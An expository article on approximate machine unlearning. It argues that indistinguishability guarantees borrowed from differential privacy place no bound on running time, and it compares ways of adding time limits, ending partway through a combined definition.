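# Approximate machine unlearning: why guarantees of indistinguishability do not bound running time

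## Machine unlearning and its two aims: forgetting and saving computation

Machine unlearning is the removal of the influence of chosen training examples from a model that has already learned from them. One straightforward method is to discard the model and train another on the remaining data. This often takes a great deal of computation, so researchers look for procedures that reach much the same result by starting from the existing model. Such a procedure aims both to leave little or no trace of the removed examples and to use less computation than retraining.

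### Why anyone removes training data

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to be forgotten", lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay". The grounds for erasure listed in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure* include withdrawn consent and unlawful processing. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) point out in *Remember What You Want to Forget* that it is less clear whether the duty extends to a model trained on the data. They cite a US Federal Trade Commission order that made a company delete the data of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms derived from those data. European regulators may even order the erasure of a model, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model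 is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), but they must weigh whether this is proportionate and whether retraining is possible.

Deleting a row from a database does not change a model already trained on it, and models can leak what they learned. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) describes an attack on a system that doses the blood thinner warfarin. An attacker with the model and some demographic facts about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy.

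Other removals are unrelated to anyone's rights. An operator may need to repair a spam filter or malware detector after an attacker has planted false examples in its training data. Data can also be wrong without an attack. For example, a member of Cao and Yang's laboratory lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for a television quiz show. The lab member then kept receiving news about the show, even after deleting the search record.

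### Full retraining as the reference answer

Let D be the full training data and A the training algorithm, so that A(D) is the trained model. The *forget set*, D_f, contains the examples to remove, and the *retain set*, D_r, contains the rest. *Full retraining* means running A from scratch on D_r alone. Because the resulting model was not trained on D_f, *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes retraining as the field's de facto gold standard, though it argues that the field should question it.

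Unlearning is measured against retraining without the forgotten data, so a model that has forgotten a photograph of a cat may still recognise the cat in it. A model retrained on thousands of other cats probably would, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) notes that on the standard definition the unlearned model should then do so too. A filter that stops a model from mentioning some subject may be useful, but it is not unlearning in this sense. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) makes this complaint about much work on large language models.

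Unlearning also aims to use less computation than retraining. Sekhari and colleagues observe that training a modern model can take weeks and resources worth millions, and a popular service may receive deletion requests continually. Even reading the retain set once takes time proportional to its size.

Most training starts from random parameters and visits the examples in random order, so two runs of full retraining on the same data give different models. There is therefore no single retrained model for an unlearning procedure to reproduce, but it can reproduce the probability distribution over models that retraining would generate. In *exact unlearning*, the output has the same distribution as A(D_r).

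Exact unlearning takes little computation for some simple models. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a model that is just the average of its training data. Suppose the data are 1,000 numbers, half of them ones and half zeros, and 100 of the ones must be removed. Someone who has kept the average and the count can recover the total of 500, subtract 100 and divide by 900. The result, about 0.444, is exactly the average that retraining would produce, but this method processes only the 100 removed numbers instead of the 900 that remain.

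### A problem of speed from the start

Cao and Yang, who coined the term "machine unlearning", gave it two goals. *Completeness* is how fully a system forgets, and *timeliness* is how much faster it does so than retraining. They cared about timeliness because a detector trained on an attacker's data stays vulnerable until someone removes that data's influence.

Their method generalises the trick with the average. Many learning algorithms use the training data only through a small number of sums. For example, a naive Bayes classifier needs only counts, such as how many malicious programs in the training data contain a given feature. If the system stores these counts, it can forget a program by subtracting one from each count the program contributed to and recomputing a few ratios. On Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining took 26 hours and unlearning took 987 milliseconds.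 The gain was far smaller on LensKit, a recommendation system, where retraining took nearly five minutes and unlearning took 45 seconds. Cao and Yang expected the advantage to shrink as the forget set grows, and thought retraining might work better for large removals.

Their notion of completeness handled randomised algorithms poorly, because it required only that the unlearned system agree with one of the systems that retraining might produce. Four years later, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, replaced this with equality of distributions, the definition of exact unlearning above. Their work was prompted by an email from UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people, reporting that some participants had withdrawn. Ginart and colleagues noted that every learning algorithm already supports perfect deletion, because one can always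 retrain, so the challenge is entirely computational. They therefore also defined efficiency, as average time over a stream of deletions. For k-means, a standard method of sorting data into clusters, they built two exact deletion procedures that ran on average more than 100 times faster than the usual algorithm across six data sets.

Such procedures depend on special structure in the learning algorithm. Ginart and colleagues therefore sketched a weaker requirement in an appendix, that the deletion procedure's output need only be close in distribution to the output of retraining. Their version bounded the probabilities in only one direction, so an observer might still see a model that the deletion procedure could never have produced and conclude that it came from retraining. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) adopted a two-sided version, which is now standard.

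### What closeness means

For any set S of possible models, write u(S) for the probability that the unlearning procedure returns a model in S, and r(S) for the probability that full retraining does. The outputs of the two procedures are *(ε, δ)-indistinguishable* if, for every such S,

$$u(S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, r(S) + \delta$$

$$r(S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, u(S) + \delta$$

The set S can be any property that a model either has or lacks, such as misclassifying a certain photograph or completing a certain person's address correctly. Take ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and suppose a retrained model has the property with probability 1%. By the first inequality, the unlearned model has it with probability at most 2.718 × 1% + 0.001%, or about 2.72%. By the second, the probability is at least (1% − 0.001%) / 2.718, or about 0.37%. If retraining never produces the property, unlearning may still produce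 it, but with probability at most 0.001%.

We can also interpret ε by imagining an observer who initially thinks the two procedures are equally likely and must guess which one produced a model. If δ = 0 and ε = 1, seeing the model can raise the observer's confidence in either answer from 50% to at most 73%. Smaller values of ε bring the two distributions closer together, and when ε = δ = 0 the definition becomes exact unlearning.

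*Approximate unlearning* aims for this kind of closeness rather than equality. The reference can be any procedure that never uses the forget set, not only plain retraining. Sekhari and colleagues, for example, compare the unlearning procedure with the same procedure run on a model trained without the forget set and given nothing to delete, so both sides of the comparison can include the procedure's noise. A method with a proof that the inequalities hold is called *certified unlearning*. Many practical methods have no such proof, and their designers rely on empirical tests of whether the model still reveals information about the forget set.

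### The loan from differential privacy

The inequalities come from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish the results of an analysis without exposing the people in the data. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe it as a promise to each person that the outcome will be essentially as likely whether or not that person takes part. In symbols, an algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record and any set S of outputs,

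$$\Pr[A(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_2) \in S] + \delta$$

One line is enough here because the two data sets can be swapped. Unlearning needs both lines because it compares two different procedures, one that used the forget set and one that never did.

Differential privacy protects everyone in advance, including people who will never request deletion. A differentially private model therefore already satisfies the unlearning guarantee for any single person, as *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) notes, so the operator can answer that person's deletion request by doing nothing. But this protection requires enough randomness to hide any one person, and hiding a group requires more. Ginart and colleagues add that the operator must usually choose the group's size at training time, before knowing how many people will request deletion.

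Unlearning can lose less accuracy than methods that ignore the identity of the forget set, because it uses information about which data to remove. Sekhari and colleagues quantify the difference for convex losses. With n training examples, d parameters and a fixed limit on the loss of accuracy, methods that ignore the forget set's identity can handle about n/√d deletions, while their method can handle about n/d^(1/4). For a model with 10,000 parameters, that is 1% of the data compared with 10%, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

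A more important difference is that unlimited computing power makes deletion trivial but leaves privacy hard to achieve. The difficulty with privacy is statistical, because accurate answers reveal information about the data. Ginart and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that publishes its entire data set unencrypted. This system has no privacy, but it could still fully support deletion.

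### How a certified method works, and how to count its cost

Many certified methods use *gradient descent*, the basic procedure for training a model. The loss measures how badly the model fits the data, and its gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. Gradient descent computes the gradient, moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats. To unlearn, one can run the same steps on the retain set, starting from the old model instead of from scratch. If few examples were removed, the old parameters should already be near the best ones for the retain set.

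How quickly gradient descent converges depends on the shape of the loss. A *strongly convex* loss has curvature of at least some positive m everywhere, and so has a single lowest point. If the curvature also never exceeds some M, then gradient descent with a suitable step size multiplies its distance from the lowest point by at most (M − m)/(M + m) at every step. If M is ten times m, at most about 13% of the original distance remains after ten steps. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large parameters has a strongly convex loss. Deep neural networks do not, so much of the theory does not apply to them.

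Gradient descent alone cannot make an unlearned model indistinguishable from a retrained one. After finitely many steps, their parameters are close but different, and an observer who knows both procedures could tell them apart from the last decimal places. To hide this difference, Neel and colleagues add random *noise* from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to every parameter before publishing the model, in both retraining and unlearning. If the two sets of parameters are at most Δ apart, their formula gives ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for noise with a standard deviation of about 4.9Δ.

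The noise also makes the model worse. *Excess risk* measures how much worse, as the model's loss minus the lowest attainable loss, and it depends on the data used to measure the loss. In the example of the average, 0.444 is the best summary of the 900 numbers that remain, so its excess risk on the retain set is zero. If the numbers came from tosses of a fair coin, however, the best prediction for new tosses is 0.5, and with squared error as the loss, the excess risk on new data is about 0.003. In both cases, more computation lowers excess risk, because more steps bring the parameters closer together and closer parameters need less noise. A comparison of running times is therefore fair only when both procedures reach the same excess risk.

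Neel and colleagues measure running time in *gradient computations*, where one computation is the gradient of the loss on a single example. A full step on a million examples therefore takes a million of them. The unit suits this comparison because retraining and unlearning by descent repeat the same operation a different number of times, whatever the hardware. The difference may not show up in clock time. When Cao and Yang tested PJScan, a detector of malicious PDF files, retraining needed 42 iterations on average and unlearning 2.4, yet the two took 157 and 156 milliseconds, because the largest data set had only 65 files and the program spent nearly all its time starting up and shutting down. Gradient counts leave out memory, which Sekhari and colleagues consider separately, since a method that must keep all the training data or many saved copies of the model may be impractical however fast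 it runs.

Cao and Yang asked for both completeness and timeliness. The pair of inequalities that later researchers adopted makes completeness precise and provable, but it contains no term for running time. A proof of (ε, δ)-indistinguishability can therefore establish forgetting, but the saving in computation has to be shown separately.

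## Why closeness to a retrained model implies nothing about time

The two inequalities that define (ε, δ)-indistinguishability constrain only the distribution of outputs. Suppose a procedure U satisfies them, and a second procedure runs U, computes a trillion gradients, discards them and then returns U's model. Its output has the same distribution as U's for every data set and every forget set, so it satisfies the same inequalities with the same ε and δ. Since the number of discarded gradients is arbitrary, a padded version of U can exceed any time limit and still satisfy the inequalities, so they imply no bound on running time.

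This argument assumes that the guarantee depends only on the distribution of the returned model and that useless work does not change that distribution. The first assumption holds as long as the observer cannot also see how long the procedure took. A stricter guarantee does not bound running time either, because adding useless work preserves the guarantee whether ε is 0 or 1.

An unlearning procedure can be slow even if nobody deliberately adds unnecessary steps. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting one number from a published sum. One can subtract the number from the sum or add up the remaining numbers again. Both methods are exact unlearning, but with a million numbers the second takes about a million times as many operations.

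Cohen and colleagues group the definitions of Cao and Yang, Ginart and colleagues, Sekhari and colleagues, and several others as definitions that perfect retraining satisfies. They set running time aside, but their grouping makes the padding argument concrete, because retraining is the method that unlearning is meant to replace.

Their own objection to the group concerns privacy. Suppose a company publishes the median of five salaries (20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand), and the person earning 50 thousand asks for deletion. If the median of an even number of values is the lower of the middle two, the company now publishes 30 thousand, the salary of someone who did not ask for deletion. Cohen and colleagues also construct a task that an algorithm can solve with differential privacy as long as nobody deletes anything. Once deletions begin, an attacker who controls a few records can delete them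 one at a time and reconstruct almost the whole data set from the retrained outputs.

Some stricter definitions exclude retraining because of what it reveals. One of them requires everything that other people see to look nearly as it would if the person had never contributed, which rules out publishing exact sums. These definitions don't bound running time either, because a procedure that satisfies them still does so when padded with extra steps.

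### Closeness, accuracy and speed

A useful unlearning procedure has to be close to its reference, accurate and fast. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) lists these as separate criteria and calls closeness "efficacy". They need to be separate because a trivial procedure can meet any two without meeting the third.

| Procedure | Close? | Accurate? | Fast? |
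|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch on the retain set | Yes, exactly | Yes | No |
| Return a fixed, untrained model | Yes, if the designer may choose the reference | No | Yes |
| Return the old model unchanged | Not in general | Usually | Yes |

The old model is usually accurate because it learned from more data than a retrained model would. But if the forget set consists of bad data, such as examples planted by an attacker, keeping the old model also keeps the damage it caused.

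Random noise gives a less extreme version of the untrained model. As *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) points out, enough noise turns any training algorithm into a certified one. For that reason the paper also requires the output to lie close to the exact minimum of the loss. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use the noise method as a baseline and give its formula. The operator takes the old model, shrinks its list of parameters to length C if it is longer, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

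$$\frac{C\sqrt{8\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

to every parameter. Two lists of length at most C are never more than 2C apart, so this noise can hide any difference between them, whatever the forget set was. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 the standard deviation is about 9.7C. In a model with 10,000 parameters, the noise then has a total length of about 970C, while the model underneath has a length of at most C. The procedure needs no gradient computations and has a valid certificate, but almost nothing of the model survives.

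### Who chooses the reference

Whether a fixed, untrained model counts as successful unlearning depends on the reference it is compared with. Ginart and colleagues use A(D_r), the output of full retraining. A fixed model fails this test because real training almost never produces it. Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, regard this as a fault in the definition, because a fixed model contains no information about anyone and is therefore a valid way to delete data, even if it is useless. Their own definition accepts any reference that is independent of the deleted record, and they ask separately for accuracy and less computation than retraining.

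Koloskova and colleagues likewise require only that some reference exists. In their definition, U is an unlearning procedure for A if there is an algorithm R, which they call a certifying algorithm, such that for every D and D_f

$$U(A(D), D, D_f) \;\approx_{\varepsilon,\delta}\; R(D_r)$$

where the symbol in the middle stands for the two inequalities. Setting R = A gives the fixed reference of Ginart and colleagues. Setting R(D_r) = U(A(D_r), D_r, ∅) gives the version of Sekhari and colleagues, in which the designer of U controls both sides. If U returns the same untrained model whatever its inputs, the two sides match perfectly and ε = δ = 0.

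A designed reference also allows subtler tricks than a constant model. In *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) derived the most accurate possible procedure when accuracy is measured only after a real deletion, as in most earlier work. Their procedure uses the sizes of the data set and the request to distinguish a real deletion from a reference run. In a reference run, it returns a random point from a wide region around the retrained optimum. In a real deletion, if ε is large compared with the number of parameters, it usually returns a point close to the old optimum. The wide region includes that point, so the probabilities stay within the permitted factor. The procedure therefore obtains its certificate by making the reference worse. Regehr and colleagues think this is against the spirit of unlearning, and propose measuring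 accuracy in both runs.

A free choice of reference causes another problem when the certificate is meant to cover every training algorithm. Gunn (2026) proves in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that an unlearning procedure with such a certificate can gain essentially nothing from the trained model. Let A be any training algorithm and x an example that is not in D. Let B be the training algorithm that behaves exactly like A unless its data include x, in which case B returns a dummy model with every parameter set to zero. The certificate also covers B, so B has a reference R that depends only on the retain set.

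Compare two runs of U. In one, the training data are D, so B returns a properly trained model, and U has to remove D_f. In the other, the training data also include x, so B returns the dummy, and U has to remove both D_f and x. The retain set is the same, so both outputs must be close to R(D_r) and hence to each other. Starting from a trained model therefore gives U nearly the same result as starting from zeros, so any accuracy in the result must come from computation during unlearning, which Gunn calls "re-training in disguise".

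How much this matters depends on ε. Comparing the two runs through R doubles ε, so at ε = 1 their probabilities can still differ by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the trained model can have some effect. Koloskova and colleagues' method for neural networks places no restrictions on the training algorithm, so Gunn's result applies to it. According to Gunn, such methods can exist because their certificates come without a proof of accuracy. So at small ε, a proof that a method is both accurate and faster than retraining must use some fact about how the original model was trained.

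### Lazy differential privacy

Returning the old model unchanged also counts as certified unlearning for up to k deletions, if the operator trained that model with enough differential privacy to hide any k people. Researchers call this approach "lazy". Its deletion time is zero, but the differential privacy makes the model less accurate.

Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, calculated the price for convex losses. With n training examples and d parameters, a suitable private training algorithm has an excess risk on new data of at most about

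$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{k\sqrt{d\,\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}$$

up to constants. The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the second is the cost of hiding k people. If the operator can tolerate an excess risk of α, solving for k gives the deletion capacity:

$$k \approx \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha\, n}{\sqrt{d\,\log(1/\delta)}}$$

For a million examples, 10,000 parameters, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁸ and α = 0.1, this comes to about 230 deletions, again ignoring constants. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the capacity. For strongly convex losses, √α replaces α, which raises the capacity in this example to about 740 deletions.

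Huang and Canonne also proved that this is the best possible order of magnitude for any procedure that stores nothing about the training data except the model. For some convex losses, no such procedure does better, however much computation it uses at deletion time, because the model doesn't contain enough information. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that different data sets can produce the same model but require very different results after the same deletion. The median is a simple example, if we take the lower of the two middle values when a set has an even number of values. The sets {1, 5, 9} and {4, 5, 6} both have a median of 5, but after the 5 is deleted, the median is 1 in the first set and 4 in the second. The old median and the deleted number aren't enough to determine which answer is right.

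Procedures that may consult the retain set avoid this limit. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024), which also defines a deletion capacity for a limited time budget, gives a method whose capacity for accuracy is of order n√α, regardless of the number of parameters. Regehr and colleagues later found a mistake in its accuracy analysis, but their corrected bound is also independent of the number of parameters. They compare the lazy approach with retraining for strongly convex losses and δ = 0. Removing k examples adds about (k/n)² to the excess risk of retraining, while the lazy approach adds d²/ε² times as much. With d = 100 parameters and ε = 1, that factor is 10,000.

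An operator who needs differential privacy for other reasons has already accepted a worse model, and Huang and Canonne describe the unlearning guarantee as a bonus in that case. If the operator needs only unlearning, using differential privacy makes the model worse from the start, even if nobody ever asks for deletion.

### Differential privacy does not bound time either

One could object that this criticism of the definition of unlearning is unfair, because the definition of differential privacy has no time limit either. A private algorithm can be padded with unnecessary steps just as easily as an unlearning algorithm. Researchers don't regard this as a defect in the definition, and they study the speed of private algorithms separately.

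The two cases differ because enough computing power solves deletion, through retraining, but does not solve privacy. A private and accurate algorithm is therefore useful even if it is slow, while a slow unlearning procedure offers no benefit over retraining unless it has some other advantage.

Accuracy is one possible advantage. Approximate unlearning may deviate slightly from retraining, and it could use that freedom to keep some of what the forget set taught the model. Regehr and colleagues determined how much this can help when the loss is strongly convex and its curvature has an upper limit. After the removal of up to k of n examples, the lowest achievable excess risk on new data is about

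$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^2 e^{-2\varepsilon/(d+2)}$$

up to constants and a factor that depends on the curvature of the loss. Retraining achieves the same expression without the exponential factor. It is therefore nearly optimal unless ε is large compared with the number of parameters d.

Suppose an operator removes 10,000 of a million examples from a model with 100 parameters. The term 1/n is 0.000001 and (k/n)² is 0.0001, so the removal accounts for most of the error. At ε = 1, the exponential factor is 0.98, which barely improves on retraining. Halving the removal term would take an ε of about 35. At that value, the certificate allows the unlearned model to have some property more than 10¹⁵ times as often as the reference, so it gives almost no guarantee of forgetting. For these losses, and for any ε that gives meaningful protection, speed is the only substantial advantage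 approximate unlearning can have over retraining.

The procedure that Regehr and colleagues use to reach the best achievable accuracy is no faster than retraining, because it computes an approximate optimum for the retain set, as retraining does, and another for the full data. They wanted to find this accuracy first because existing methods differ so much in accuracy that their running times are hard to compare. Whether a procedure can match it without a full pass over the data is an open question.

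### The weights do not show which computation produced them

The designers of many practical methods offer weaker evidence than a certificate, showing only that the weights of one unlearned model are close to those of one retrained model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that such evidence does not even establish that anyone ran an unlearning procedure.

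The argument relies on a technique called forging. Neural networks usually learn from small batches of examples, and each training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch. An operator with a complete log of the training run can find every step that used a deleted example and search for a batch without that example whose average gradient is almost the same. Substituting these batches produces a log in which the same weights seem to come from training on the retain set alone. If unlearning only meant having weights that the retain set could have produced, the operator could satisfy the definition without changing the model.

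Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the algorithm, and that an auditor has to check which algorithm the operator ran. Certified methods need the same check, because a proof about one procedure doesn't apply if the operator used another.

Later work suggests that forging a convincing log is harder than it first appeared. Honest runs of the same training step can differ slightly because of rounding on different hardware, but *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that the errors in existing forged logs are often several orders of magnitude larger. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under an assumption about the data distribution, that a randomly drawn example almost never works as a forged substitute. Both results help an auditor who has the training log, but one who has only the final weights still cannot tell whether the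 operator retrained for a week or did nothing.

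## Ways to write a time limit into the definition

Indistinguishability does not limit running time, so a fast procedure needs a separate time limit. This limit is often informal. For example, *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) defines unlearning by similarity to the retrained model and lists efficiency as a further property of a good method, meaning only that the method should take less time than retraining.

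*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) defines "computational unlearning" to mean that an observer with limited computing power cannot tell the unlearned model from one trained without the forget set. The limit applies only to the observer, so despite its name, the definition does not bound the running time of the unlearning procedure.

Two small examples help to compare the more precise proposals. One is the average again, now of a million numbers, which takes about a million additions to compute but only a subtraction and a division to update from the stored sum and count. The other example is a least-squares regression with n = 1,000,000 training examples and d = 100 parameters. Let X be the table of inputs, with one row per example, and y the list of outputs. The best parameters are

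$$w = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Computing the matrix B = XᵀX takes about nd², or 10 billion, multiplications. Deleting an example with inputs x subtracts xxᵀ from B, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one:

$$(B - xx^\top)^{-1} = B^{-1} + \frac{B^{-1}x\,x^\top B^{-1}}{1 - x^\top B^{-1}x}$$

This takes about d², or 10,000, multiplications, up to a small constant. Both deletions are exact.

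### Amortised time over a stream of deletions

Ginart and colleagues consider an operator who trains once and then handles q deletion requests one at a time, producing a new model after each. The amortised time is the total divided by the number of requests:

$$\frac{T_{\text{train}} + T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_q}{q}$$

where T₁ is the time for the first deletion, and so on. They take the expected value of this quantity when the requests are random. Training has to read each of the n examples at least once, so the amortised time is at least of order n/q, even if deletions take almost no time. An algorithm that reaches this lower bound is *deletion efficient*. More exactly, they let the number of requests grow as q = nᵃ, for some a between 0 and 1, and require an amortised time of order at most n¹⁻ᵃ.

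With a thousand requests, the lower bound for the average is about 1,000 operations per request. Subtraction takes about 1,002, and recomputing the average every time takes about a million. For the regression, the exact update takes about 10 million multiplications per request, and retraining takes about 10 billion.

Amortised time can hide a very slow deletion, because the original training accounts for nearly all of the 10 million. If one of the thousand requests required retraining the regression from scratch, the amortised time would only double, but that request would take a million times as long as the others.

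Counting the training time also has the advantage of including work done to prepare for deletions. An operator could train a million extra models in advance, each without one of the examples, and then look up the right one when a deletion is requested. Sekhari and colleagues reject this kind of preparation because of the storage it needs. Amortised time also includes the computation needed to train the extra models.

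Ginart and colleagues tested their definition on k-means, which finds clusters by assigning each point to the nearest centre, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating. Their first algorithm, Q-k-means, rounds the centres to a randomly shifted grid after each move and saves the intermediate results. When a deletion request arrives, the operator checks whether any rounded centre would have been different without the deleted point. Removing one point from a large cluster barely moves its average, so the rounded centres usually stay the same and the operator can keep the model. If any centre would have been different, or if the point was one of the initial centres, the operator retrains from scratch. With a grid spacing of g, the expected time for q deletions from d-dimensional data is of order q²d^(5/2)/g, regardless of the number of training points. A coarser grid makes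 deletion faster but the clusters less accurate.

The other algorithm, DC-k-means, randomly divides the data into parts, clusters each part, and then clusters the resulting centres. After a deletion, the operator reruns only the clustering of the part that contained the point and the final clustering of the centres. With a million points in 1,000 parts and ten clusters, that means processing about 1,000 points and 10,000 centres instead of the whole data set. According to the paper's analysis, both algorithms can reach the n/q lower bound only up to about √n deletions, or 1,000 for a million points.

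In the experiments, each algorithm trained once and then handled 1,000 random deletions, while the baseline retrained after every deletion. The speed-ups in amortised time varied widely:

| Data set | Points | Dimensions | Q-k-means | DC-k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celltype | 12,009 | 10 | 163× | 16× |
| Covtype | 15,120 | 52 | 13× | 13× |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 2.2× | 25× |
| Postures | 74,975 | 15 | 64× | 23× |
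| Gaussian (synthetic) | 100,000 | 25 | 526× | 34× |
| Botnet | 1,018,298 | 115 | 584× | 71× |

On Botnet, Q-k-means reduced the amortised time from 608 seconds to about one second. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with many dimensions for its size, it reduced the time by only about half. The clustering loss was within 12% of the baseline on five of the data sets, but on Celltype it was 16% higher for Q-k-means and 44% higher for DC-k-means.

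These results depend on random requests. Ginart and colleagues left hostile requests to future work, but they described what an attacker could do by seeing the algorithm's internal state. With Q-k-means, the attacker can keep deleting initial centres and force a full retraining each time. The output is still exactly right, but the speed advantage disappears. With DC-k-means, the attacker can keep deleting points from the same part. This doesn't slow the algorithm down, but the data is no longer divided randomly in the way that exact unlearning requires.

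*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) makes a similar assumption. It studies predictors that depend on only a small core set of the training examples. Deleting any other example takes no computation, so the expected time per deletion is low when requests are uniformly random. If all the requests are for core examples, every deletion requires computation.

### A fixed budget for each deletion

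Even when the average time is low, one person's request can be slow. Neel and colleagues therefore limit every update to a fixed number of gradient computations and require the operator to finish each update before the next arrives. Updates can be additions or deletions.

Let Cᵢ be the cost of the i-th update. An unlearning algorithm is *strong* if its error does not depend on the length of the update stream and Cᵢ/C₁ grows no faster than log i. It is *weak* if its error is still independent of the length but Cᵢ/C₁ grows at least as fast as some power of i. Neel and colleagues classify the k-means work as weak because its time per deletion grows in proportion to the number of deletions. One of their own methods, for convex losses that are not strongly convex, is also weak because its i-th update takes i² times as many steps as its first.

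The exact updates for the average and the regression are strong, since every deletion takes the same time. But retraining from scratch after every request is also strong, because the definition compares the running time of later updates with that of the first update, not with that of retraining. Neel and colleagues compare each of their methods with retraining separately from the definition.

Their main method continues gradient descent from the old model and adds noise before publication. When the model is the average of the numbers, this saves no time over retraining. If the loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)², the curvature is 1 everywhere, and one full gradient step reaches the average of the remaining numbers from any starting point. Unlearning and retraining therefore both take one pass over the 999,999 remaining numbers.

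The regression gives a better result, if a penalty on large parameters makes its loss strongly convex. Let m and M be the lowest and highest curvature, as before, and let L be an upper limit on the size of the gradient for any one example. Deleting one example then moves the optimum by at most 2L/(mn). Retraining may have to start much farther away, at a distance of up to b, the width of the region of permitted parameters. To make up for this, retraining needs about

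$$\frac{\ln\!\left(b\,m\,n/2L\right)}{\ln\!\left((M+m)/(M-m)\right)}$$

more steps than unlearning. If M = 10m and bm/2L = 1, this is 69 steps for a million examples. An operator who takes ten steps after a deletion would need 79 to reach similar accuracy by retraining, so unlearning takes 10 million gradient computations instead of 79 million. Even this is far slower than the exact update for least squares. Descent is more useful for losses such as that of logistic regression, which have no exact update.

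Neel and colleagues also distinguish between the published model and what the operator keeps. In the version above, the operator publishes a noisy model but secretly keeps the parameters without noise as the starting point for the next update. The guarantee holds against someone who sees only the published models, but not against someone who copies the operator's files. Neel and colleagues call unlearning *perfect* if the saved state also satisfies the guarantee. The operator then keeps only the noisy model, so each new descent must first recover from the noise.

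This recovery takes extra steps. For the regression with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, their formulas require at least about 47 steps for the first deletion and about 50 for the millionth. Retraining to the same accuracy would take about 102, so deletion with a clean internal state still takes only about half as many steps. For the average, a clean state takes no extra steps, because the stored sum and count keep no trace of a number once it is subtracted. The million models prepared in advance would fail this test, since almost all of them still depend on the deleted example.

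### Counting deletions instead of operations

One can also fix the limit and ask how many deletions fit within it. Sekhari and colleagues define *deletion capacity* in this way, using a limit on error. Let F be a model's expected loss on new data and F* the lowest attainable value. The capacity is the largest k for which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|D_f|\le k} F\big(U(D_f)\big)\right] - F^* \le 0.01$$

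where U(D_f) is the model after the deletion of D_f. The expectation covers random training data and the randomness of the algorithms, and the maximum means that the worst possible choice of k examples from those data must still satisfy the limit.

Suppose the million numbers come from tosses of a fair coin, with one for heads and zero for tails, and someone deletes only ones. If the data began with equal numbers of each, the average falls by k/(2(n − k)), and the excess risk under squared error is the square of that fall. The risk reaches 0.01 when k = n/6, so the capacity is about 167,000 deletions. Recomputing the average has the same capacity as subtraction, because the definition does not include running time. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that, for some problems, no procedure can delete more than a certain fraction of the data within the error limit, even with the whole retain set.

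Their own method takes a single Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss, and then adds noise to cover the approximation error. A least-squares loss is quadratic, so the step is exact and their formula sets the noise to zero. The method takes time of order kd² plus the time to invert a d-by-d matrix, regardless of the number of training examples. For one deletion in the regression, this is less than 70,000 operations. For general convex losses, they note that retraining becomes faster when k is large enough, but the capacity still counts those deletions.

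*The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* defines *computational deletion capacity* as the largest number of examples that an operator can remove within a time budget T. It defines *utility deletion capacity* as the largest number that the operator can remove while keeping the model's error within a limit. Each is easy to maximise alone, because retraining gives the highest utility capacity and a model that ignores the data gives the highest computational capacity.

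With a budget of a million operations, the regression's exact update can handle about 100 deletions, so time is the tighter limit. For the average, the same budget is enough to subtract almost all the numbers, so the error limit of 167,000 is reached first. A method that takes the same time for every request has a computational capacity of zero until T reaches that time, and then it can delete anything. For gradient descent, the capacity depends on how far a deletion moves the optimum. The paper leaves open how many deletions are possible under joint limits on time, error and indistinguishability. Its budget T is an absolute time, so a procedure can stay within it and still be slower than retraining.

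### A combined definition

The definition below requires a procedure to forget, remain accurate and run faster than retraining on every request. It combines the proposals above, and none of those papers states it in this form.

Choose ε, δ, a maximum forget-set size k, an excess risk α, a time fraction τ below 1 and a probability β. Let T_U be the time that the unlearning procedure U takes, and T_R the time that full retraining takes to reach excess risk α on the retain set. As before, R is a reference that never uses the forget set. Then U is a *time-bounded unlearning procedure* for the training algorithm A if, for every data set D and every forget set D_f of at most k examples:

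1. U(A(D), D, D_f) and R(D_r) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.
2. Both outputs have an expected excess risk of at most α on the retain set.
3. The time limit holds except with probability β:

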